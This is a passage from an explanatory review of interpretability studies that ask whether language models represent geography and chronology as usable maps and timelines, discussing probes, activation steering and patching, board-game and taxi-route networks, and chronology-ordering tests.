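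For 1,400 works, Modell added the list for a target year to the last token of the title at each of the model's 32 layers. Modell then measured the probability that the model gave a release date within two years of the target. The changes worked best at layer 8 or 14, depending on the work's real decade. They lost most of their effect after layer 15 and all of it by layer 20, probably because the model had already copied the date from the title to later tokens.

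This experiment is more convincing than the ones on cities for two reasons. Except for targets in the 1950s, the changes hardly affected the probability that the model would answer with a year, so general damage is unlikely to explain the results. Modell also changed only the title, so the change could not directly favour particular digits where the model writes the date. However, the effect was far from complete, which Modell describes as "some success", and the experiment covers only one kind of question. A model that stored each release date as an isolated fact would also pass this test, provided that it stored dates in a common format.

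Modell fitted a surface to 17,381 places in the United States in the same way, but did not steer along it. After a rotation meant to make each feature as localised as possible, many of the features that made up the surface each picked out a single state. The same rotation separated the time features into decades.

### Positions described in the prompt

Other researchers have intervened on positions described in the prompt. These experiments can show whether a model computes with positions at all, but not whether it uses the ones it has stored for real cities.

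Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, gave a small Llama model sentences such as "The cup is above the table" and found directions in its activations for relations such as "above" and "left". When they added one of these directions to the activations and asked where the object was, the model gave the answer they were steering towards 74.3% of the time. This worked every time for "above", "below" and "left", but only 5% of the time for "behind". They made the change at the final token, just before the model answered, so the change could have made the word "left" more likely without affecting where the model represented the cup.

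In *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026), An, Yang and colleagues intervened earlier in the computation. In one task, Qwen2.5-7B was given a list of moves from a starting point and chose the final position from four options. They reversed one move, such as "left" to "right", ran the model on the altered list, and copied middle-layer activations from that run into the original one. The model's output shifted towards the position that the altered moves lead to, most strongly at layers 14 to 18.

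They also used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits each activation into many features, few of which are active at once. Deleting the most important spatial features lowered accuracy by 14.5% on this task and by 29% on another, in which the model had to work out which way someone was facing after a series of turns. Deleting features unrelated to space had almost no effect.

The 29% figure is the weaker evidence of the two. The model's best accuracy on the turning task was 28%, compared with 25% for guessing among four options. An accuracy of 28% can't fall by 29 points, so the drop must be relative, which would leave accuracy at about 20%. With 200 test questions, guessing could plausibly produce either score. Probes also found almost no information about the direction faced. The result for moves is stronger, because the model had answered up to 62% of those questions correctly.

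An and colleagues found that only 12 to 18% of the spatial features overlapped between tasks. If a model stores geography in the same way, changing a city's position for one kind of question might not change the model's answers to other kinds.

An experiment with real places has so far revealed little about how a model uses their positions. De Sabbata, Baiju and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Geographic Relative Space in Large Language Models through Activation Patching*, gave a small Gemma model the names of 249 places in the United Kingdom. They took activations from a prompt that described the place as "near" an unnamed city and copied them into prompts that put it a stated distance away, such as two hundred miles. Copying had the strongest effect at the end of the stated number, in the early layers. Because both prompts named the same place, these preliminary results mostly show how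 the model processes phrases such as "two hundred miles".

### The model does use country labels

Experiments on countries have produced clearer results. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) tested Gemma-2-27B on questions that a model can answer by first working out a country, such as the capital of the country that a city is in, or the calling code for a landmark. The study took the activity of a few attention heads, the units that bring in information from earlier tokens, from a question about a city and a capital and inserted it into a question about a landmark or a university and a calling code. In one set of tests, this made the calling code for the first question's country the model's first choice about 60% of the time.

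The model therefore seems to use the same country information for different kinds of place and question. None of the experiments on coordinates has found similar reuse. This also limits what the tests on GPT-Neo can show, because a model can name a city's country from a country label without using the city's position. Showing that a model uses coordinates requires questions that can't be answered from a label.

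### Moving one city and nothing else

A decisive experiment would move one city and check everything that ought to follow. Denver is a convenient example, at about 40°N, 105°W. Researchers could move it 15 degrees east, to a point near Springfield, Illinois, with

$$h' = h + W(W^TW)^{-1}\delta$$

$W$ has one column of probe weights for latitude and one for longitude. Because $\delta$ is (0, 15), the decoded latitude stays the same. If the model's answers depend on the decoded position, they should change as follows.

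| Question | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| How far is Denver from Chicago? | 1,480 km | 320 km |
| How far is Denver from Salt Lake City? | 600 km | 1,860 km |
| In which direction is Denver from Kansas City? | West | East |
| Which time zone is Denver in? | Mountain | Central |
| Is Denver nearer to Boulder or Springfield? | Boulder | Springfield |
| When did settlers found Denver? | 1858 | 1858 |
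| How far is Chicago from Salt Lake City? | 2,030 km | 2,030 km |

One distance should shrink while another grows, and a general push towards larger numbers could not produce both changes. A damaged activation would probably make the answer about the founding date wrong as well. Country labels could not explain the changes in distance either, because every place in the table is in the United States.

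State labels could produce most of this effect if the change happened to replace "Colorado" with "Illinois". Smaller moves would test for this. Colorado extends about three degrees east of Denver, so moving Denver one or two degrees east should leave its state unchanged but bring it about 85 kilometres closer to Kansas City per degree. If the model used a map, the distances it gave would change smoothly as the city moved, whereas if it used state labels, they would stay the same until the city crossed a border and then jump.

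Time zones need separate treatment because governments set them, and a model may have memorised them by state. The time of sunrise depends more directly on longitude, and should be an hour earlier after a move of 15 degrees east. *Around the World in 24 Hours* (2025) provides questions about time and place that cover 289 cities and 37 time zones.

The earlier experiments suggest making the change at the city's name, in the early or middle layers, where Modell's changes to dates worked, rather than at the final token. Heinzerling and Inui changed five neighbouring layers at once, partly because later layers can undo a change made at only one. Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2026), in *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, note that most interventions have targeted discrete features, and offer a method for setting a continuous one to a chosen value. Researchers should also compare the new activation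 with those of real cities near Springfield, to check that the model could have produced it.

The model has to answer the questions correctly before anything is changed. Llama-2 often could not, so the experiment needs a newer open-weight model. It also needs a few hundred cities and, for comparison, random and irrelevant changes of the same size.

If all the geographical answers changed together and the other answers did not change, the model would be using the decoded position as a position. Williams's proposed comparison would still be needed to tell whether this works because the layout matches the Earth or because it matches word statistics. If nothing changed, the model might not use the layout, or it might have taken the location from another copy that the researchers had not altered. A mixed result would be easier to interpret. For example, if answers about distance changed but answers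 about direction did not, the model would probably be using separate shortcuts for the two.

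## Whether stored places and dates can be combined and updated

Because Lisbon's latitude is constant, a network can store it once and supply it by looking up that single name. Lookup is not enough for a taxi's position halfway through a ride, which the network has to compute from the starting point and the turns so far, and update with each new turn.

Coordinate probes decode fixed values, but they don't show whether a model can compare two of them, add a new one, or work out a position it has never stored. Networks trained on board games and taxi rides are a useful comparison because their tasks involve states that keep changing.

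### Boards and taxi rides

In Othello, each move turns over the opposing discs that it traps, so one disc can change colour many times in a game. In 2022 Kenneth Li, Viégas, Wattenberg and others trained a network to predict the next move from the earlier moves, and found that they could decode the board from its activations. When they edited the activations so that the decoded board changed, the network's predicted moves changed to suit the new board. A year later Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Wattenberg did the same with linear edits, using probes that distinguished the current player's discs from the opponent's.

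The coordinate studies have matched the first half of this result but not the second. In Othello, whether a move is legal depends on discs in up to eight directions, so a network that uses its representation of the board has to combine several squares to make one prediction. Decoding Lisbon's latitude as 38.7°N doesn't require combining anything. A working model is also much easier to find in Othello, because every legal move depends on the board, while very few sentences depend on a town's latitude.

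Even when the state changes, a network can score well on a probe and predict well but still have a poor map. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained networks on routes through Manhattan, which they represented as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each route listed an origin, a destination and then moves such as "north" or "southwest". One network learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes on maps with street lengths altered to imitate traffic, and a third from random walks.

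The researchers doubted that legal predictions are strong evidence of a map. They illustrated this with a version of Connect Four in which each of the seven columns holds 1,000 discs and play continues until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, will still make a legal move in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full.

They therefore added two measures. Compression tests whether a network treats two routes to the same intersection alike. On a simple grid, going north and then east leads to the same corner as going east and then north, so a taxi with the same destination should have the same options after either route. Distinction tests whether the network finds the continuations that are possible from one state but not from another. They also replaced some of the network's chosen turns with random legal ones, much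 as a road closure forces a detour, and checked whether it still reached the destination. A true map would score 1 on every measure in the table.

| Measure | Shortest routes | Altered shortest routes | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next turn is legal | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Linear probe finds the current intersection | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Compression | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Distinction (recall) | 0.20 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
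| Valid routes with no detours | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Valid routes with 10% of turns replaced | 0.08 | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| Valid routes with 75% of turns replaced | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.74 |

Vafa and colleagues then drew the street map that best fitted 6,400 routes from the random-walk network. It contained streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that do not exist. When they added random errors to correct routes at the network's error rate, the resulting map was much closer to Manhattan, so such errors don't explain the impossible streets and flyovers.

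The compression scores probably make the networks look worse than they are. A continuation counts as possible if the network gives each turn in it a probability above 1%, so a turn given a probability of 1.1% after one route and 0.9% after the other counts as a failure. The detour test has no such threshold, and the random-walk network did very well on it until random turns replaced most of its own. That network seems to have something fairly close to a street map, with some errors. The networks trained on shortest routes do not, even though a linear probe finds their position more than 90% of the time.

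The main lesson for geographic probes is that a probe tests the positions that arise in familiar inputs, and a network can fail as soon as it has to continue from an unfamiliar one. The range of the training data also mattered more than the probe score would suggest. Vafa and colleagues found the same with two Othello networks from the 2022 study. Both did similarly well on legal moves and on probes, but when the researchers forced unusual moves, the network trained on championship games failed at once, while the one trained on synthetic games kept playing almost perfectly. Ordinary writing about places is probably more like championship games than random walks, because people often mention that Paris is the capital of France but hardly ever give the bearing from one small town to another.

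Full-size language models showed a similar gap on puzzles about three people and three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single answer, but when two sets of clues allowed the same seating plans, it often accepted different further clues after each. It scored 0.21 on this test, called compression, and no model scored above 0.53. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones might do better. In *Large Language Models*, a paper on using such models in economics, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025) called the evidence for world models "at best mixed". Mullainathan and Rambachan had both worked on the taxi study.

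### Adding a city to the map

It should also be possible to add new places to a map. Someone who learns a new town's bearings to two others can estimate its distance from a third without further teaching. Park's small networks passed this test when they learned about the invented Atlantic cities, called Atlantis, from questions about angles, but failed it when they learned from questions about distances.

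Park scored the transfer to other kinds of question on a scale from 0, for no improvement, to 1, for answers as accurate as those about ordinary cities. For questions with numerical answers, the score is

$$\frac{\log(E_0 / E)}{\log(E_0 / E_{\text{ordinary}})}$$

where $E_0$ is the error on the new cities before the extra training, $E$ is the error afterwards, and $E_{\text{ordinary}}$ is the error on ordinary cities. If the extra training cuts the error from 1,000 to 100 and the error on ordinary cities is 10, the score is 0.5. The logarithm gives a cut from 1,000 to 100 the same credit as a cut from 100 to 10.

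The next experiment trained the network on two kinds of question about Atlantis at once. Since both kinds describe the same cities consistently, Park expected each pair to do as well as the better of its two members:

$$\text{score}(j \text{ and } k) = \max\big(\text{score}(j),\ \text{score}(k)\big)$$

Seven kinds of question make 21 pairs. The pairs that included distance fell short of this prediction, so adding correct information about distances could make the network less able to use the new cities.

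Park fitted a probe to 4,000 ordinary cities and then applied it to the new cities in Atlantis. The probe placed them fairly well after the network had trained on angles and compass directions, but failed completely after it had trained on distances and perimeters. Across all pairs of training tasks, the probe's errors on Atlantis were nearly ten times as large when one of the tasks was distance. A network that had Atlantis in its data from the start located it as accurately as anywhere else, so the cities' mid-ocean position doesn't explain the errors.

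New cities therefore joined the shared map if they were in the training data from the beginning, or if later training used suitable questions, none of them about distance. Networks trained only on distances had developed a thread-like layout that resembled the others least. Park conjectures that later training on distances stores new cities in parts of the activations that the shared map does not use, but describes the findings as correlational and does not claim to know the mechanism. The experiment tested whether cities could be added to the map, not whether stored locations could be revised, because the correct answers about the original cities stayed the same after Atlantis was added.

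Evidence from a full-size language model is more encouraging. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 extra training on the distances and directions between known cities and five places, including Paris, that were identified only as "City" followed by a random number. The known cities were all at least 2,000 kilometres away, so that the model could not locate a place just from its neighbours.

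Paris is about 5,840 kilometres from New York and 6,480 from Nairobi. At most two points on Earth satisfy both distances, and a rough direction is enough to choose between them. To use these distances, a model needs the positions of New York and Nairobi and a way to combine those positions. When the researchers asked for the real name of each numbered city, the model was right 56% of the time on average across ten training runs with different names and data orders. It could also answer questions about each city's country and local food.

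No single training sentence contained the answer, so the model must have combined many of them with what it already knew. This is some of the best evidence that a language model can add a new item to its stored geography. But plenty of texts state how far Paris is from other large cities, and the model might have recognised a familiar set of distances without placing anything on a map. A small town would be a better test. The model also did worse on distances to cities within 2,000 kilometres of the unnamed places. A model using a map would give short distances as readily as long ones, although Treutlein and colleagues suspected that the model had trouble producing numbers outside the range it had trained on.

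### Comparing two places or two dates

The simplest way to combine two stored facts is to compare them. El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning*, asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct whether one person was born or died before another, and whether one place had a higher latitude than another. They used only people and places whose year or latitude the model had given correctly when asked about each separately.

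The model chose correctly for 75.6% of births and 74.8% of deaths with the best of ten wordings. With the worst wordings, it did no better than guessing. For latitude, even the best wording gave only 56%. The model could state both latitudes to the degree, but it rarely did better than chance when comparing them. Lack of precision can't explain this, since two places chosen at random usually differ by many degrees.

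The researchers then tested whether the model used the decodable values to make its comparisons. They found a direction in the activations that varied with the year or latitude, pushed the second name's activation along it, and counted how often the answer flipped between yes and no. For births and deaths, this flipped far more answers than pushing in a random direction did. For latitude, the difference was much smaller, as expected if the model was mostly guessing. The pushes worked only in roughly the first half of the layers.

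This is better evidence for a usable timeline than a probe could give, because the question involves two people and the researchers changed only one of them. But counting flips is a blunt measure, since it would treat every reversal as a success. Cristiano Ronaldo was born in 1985 and Lionel Messi in 1987, so the model should answer that Ronaldo was born first. Moving Messi's birth to 1980 should reverse that answer, but moving it to 2020 should not. Recording the year at which each answer flips would show whether the model compares the two dates or only reacts to an unusual activation.

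Putting a longer list in order requires many comparisons that agree with one another. Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman (2025), in *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?*, first checked that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 could give the correct year of every event in a set from the twentieth century, then asked it to put shuffled lists of those events in chronological order. It ordered all 20 pairs correctly, but only 45% of the lists of five, 10% of the lists of ten and none of the lists of 20.

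The fall looks like a timeline breaking down, but most of it follows from the scoring. For lists of five and ten, the rank correlations imply that the model put about 94% of pairs in the right order. If errors were independent, the chance of getting all ten pairs in a list of five right would be

$$0.94^{10} \approx 0.54$$

For the 45 pairs in a list of ten, it would be about 0.06. Both figures are close to the observed 0.45 and 0.10. The model was about equally good at placing any two events in short and long lists, but longer lists gave it more chances to make a mistake.

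The model's mistakes are puzzling because it had every year right, so retrieving each year and sorting the numbers would have scored 100%. It may sort with imprecise versions of the dates, but if that were the only problem, spacing the events further apart should have helped more than it did. When Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman used events mostly separated by 50 to 200 years, the model still ordered only 55% of lists of five and 20% of lists of ten correctly.

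Some of the mistakes come from handling the list and have nothing to do with how the model stores dates. When asked to order US presidents, GPT-4.1 left out at least one name in 42 of 200 trials. When it had 43 presidents to order, 95% of the time it added presidents who were not on the list.

### Words for direction and distance

If a model has axes for space, it should be able to combine them. An object that is above and to the left of a table has moved along two axes at once, so adding the model's direction for "above" to its direction for "left" should give its direction for the combination. Tehenan and colleagues tested this in a small Llama model by averaging its activations for sentences with each relation:

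$$\mu_{\text{above-left}} \approx \mu_{\text{above}} + \mu_{\text{left}}$$

The researchers measured the match by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. In the full activations, the average similarity for four diagonal relations was 0.40, an angle of about 67 degrees. After they reduced the activations to a few principal components, the average rose to 0.99, or about 6 degrees.

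The paper emphasises the second figure, which is less impressive than it looks because the reduction discards most of the ways in which the combined relation could differ from the sum. The similarity of 0.40 is still meaningful, since two random directions in thousands of dimensions would have a similarity close to 0. But a sentence that puts the cup above and to the left of the table contains both "above" and "left", so its activation may reflect both words even if the model never computes the cup's position.

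In the full activations, "left" and "right" were close to exact opposites, with a match of 0.82 to 0.97 depending on the layer. "In front" and "behind" hardly matched as opposites, at 0.07 to 0.12, and the researchers could rarely steer the model towards "behind". Any internal space this model has is much better organised from side to side than from front to back. An and colleagues' task, in which their model had to add up a list of moves, is a stronger test of composition because the final position need not appear in the list.

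A natural question about real places is whether a model can combine a town with a distance. De Sabbata and colleagues came close to testing this with prompts that placed a British town either "near" a city or a stated distance from it, and left the model to name the city. They copied activations from the "near" prompt into the distance prompt and measured how much closer this brought the model's next-word probabilities to those it gave after "near".

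Copying had a much larger effect for long distances than for short ones, except for "a hundred miles" and "a thousand miles". De Sabbata and colleagues suggest that the model may process these two phrases less literally. This is plausible, since people often say "a hundred miles away" when they only mean "far away".

The measure doesn't record which city the model names, even though a map would affect that choice. For a place a hundred miles from Leicester, London and York would be good answers, since each is about 90 miles away, but Nottingham would be a bad one, at about 20. A model that only associated Leicester with other cities might well answer Nottingham whatever the distance. For "a thousand miles", no British city would be correct. Scoring the answers this way wouldn't require access to activations, and patching could then show which part of the model had used the distance.

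Models in the 2025 experiment were given a latitude and longitude and asked whether the point was on land or water, so they never had to find a position from a name. One reader suggested making this a test of composition by naming a city, specifying a distance north and east of it, and asking whether the resulting point is on land or water. A point 300 kilometres north of Paris is in the North Sea, while a point 300 kilometres east is in Lorraine. To answer, the model would need the city's stored position, the effect of the move and the outline of the coast.

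The compression test from the taxi study could then apply here too. The same point in the North Sea is about 90 kilometres south and 175 kilometres west of Amsterdam. A model with one map should give the same answer from both cities, even if the answer is wrong. If the answers often differed, the model would probably have separate knowledge of each city's surroundings. The reader who proposed the test expected something in between, an image that was accurate near Paris and more distorted farther away.

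### Layouts that a model builds and does not use

A model that fails to combine stored positions could lack a layout, or it could have one that it can't use. Two studies from 2026 distinguished between these possibilities for non-geographic layouts.

In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) placed unrelated words on an imaginary grid or line and gave models a long list of words produced by wandering from one square to the next. After enough text, the models had built a small map of the layout from the prompt alone, in which words on neighbouring squares had similar activations and words far apart had dissimilar ones.

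The researchers then tested whether the models could use it. They gave several examples of a rule, such as pairing each word with the one two squares below it, and asked the model to apply the rule to a new word. Three Gemma 3 models and OLMo-2-13B mostly did badly, and their best accuracy on grids was around 40%, on the four-by-four version. When the rule was to move one square, a model could get about a third of the grid answers right by guessing any word that had appeared next to the new word.

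Failure to understand the rule explained only part of the models' difficulty. When the researchers listed each word's coordinates in the prompt, accuracy rose substantially and some models passed 75%. The layout in the activations also became fainter when the same words appeared in the examples. The models even struggled to continue the original list when a few formatting tokens separated it from their answer, although they did this well without the gap. Lepori and colleagues concluded that layouts learned in this way are "largely inert", meaning that a probe can find them but later processing makes little use of them.

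GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 models, which write out their reasoning before answering, did better when the words lay along a line, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. The Gemini models scored almost perfectly when given the coordinates in writing, so they too had trouble with the layout, not the rule. These results may not hold for the stronger models released since.

The results also don't carry over directly to a real city like Lisbon. A layout invented in a prompt is new to the model, whereas training on trillions of tokens gives later layers many chances to learn to use a real city's position. The study shows that an ordinary language model can contain a decodable map and be unable to do simple things with it, but whether this happens with real geography has not been tested.

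The gap can be very wide. In *Decodable but Not Actionable*, Liang, Cheng and Wajid (2026) gave eight language models the numbers that describe lines and circles in engineering drawings and asked them to pick the relation between two shapes, such as parallel or tangent, from eight options. They scored both probes and the models' own answers by macro-F1, which weights all eight options equally, however common each is. Guessing would score about 0.125.

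Probes scored between 0.683 and 0.725, while the models' own answers scored between 0.028 and 0.344. Mistral-7B gave the same answer 99.8% of the time. Correcting for the models' preferences for particular answers raised their scores slightly, to between 0.142 and 0.380.

Some of the probes' success had little to do with what the models had learned. Probes on networks of the same design with random weights scored 0.475 to 0.546, because the numbers in the prompt already determine many of the relations. Probes on trained models scored clearly higher, so training had made the relations easier to extract, but it had not enabled the models to name them.

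Liang and colleagues then trained three of the models on just 400 examples, which raised their scores from between 0.089 and 0.141 to between 0.637 and 0.699. The training may have connected information the models already held to the right words, or it may have taught them new features. The researchers accept that their experiment can't distinguish the two. A similar experiment on places would be worth doing. Suppose that training on a few hundred questions about direction let a model answer accurately about thousands of other towns, and that the same training did much less for a model with no decodable layout. It would then be hard to argue that the first model had held only isolated facts.

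### What a right answer leaves open

Many current models can put events in order and calculate distances, but the presidents test shows why this does not prove that they have a timeline and a map. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet ordered every list perfectly, up to all 43 names, when it could write out its reasoning first. Without that step, it failed on long lists much as GPT-4.1 did. GPT-5 was also perfect with medium or high reasoning effort, but lost accuracy quickly with minimal effort.

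Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman reproduce some of Claude's written reasoning. The model wrote down the presidents' terms in office, then marked the names that were not on the list, and then gave the rest in order. Each date is a fact about one person, so a lookup can supply it. Once the dates are written down, the model only has to sort them, which a system with no internal timeline could do.

Distances work the same way. A model asked how far Scranton is from Peoria can write that Scranton is at 41.4°N, 75.7°W and Peoria at 40.7°N, 89.6°W, apply the usual formula, and get about 1,170 kilometres. If asked to imagine Scranton at 50°W, it can replace the longitude and repeat the calculation. The new answer would be correct even though the model had never represented the two cities in relation to each other before it began to write.

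Together, the model and its written working can fairly be described as having all that a usable map requires, namely stored positions and a rule for combining them. That is enough for someone who only wants reliable distances, but the probing dispute is about the model's activations. The coordinates the model writes for Scranton might come from the same position that a probe decodes when the model processes the name, or from a separate memory of how Wikipedia gives them. Shifting the decoded position and checking whether the written coordinates shift too would help to distinguish these possibilities.

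Tools weaken the inference further, because a model with access to a mapping service can pass on the place names and report the result. Even the positions then come from outside the model, so a correct answer is mainly evidence about the mapping service.

A model that replies only "1,170 kilometres" may still have done a long calculation, because models such as GPT-5 reason before they answer without showing the user that reasoning. Researchers can avoid this problem by using an open-weight model without tools and making it answer immediately. They would still need to ask about obscure pairs of towns, to rule out memorised distances.

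Wrong answers under these conditions would be hard to interpret as well. Some models can't compare two latitudes that they can recall, and some make mistakes when tracking a list even though they can recall its dates. Turning off reasoning may also have other effects on a model. When Lepori and colleagues turned it off in the Gemini models, Gemini 2.5 Pro got worse at using the imaginary grids and lines, but the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes got substantially better.
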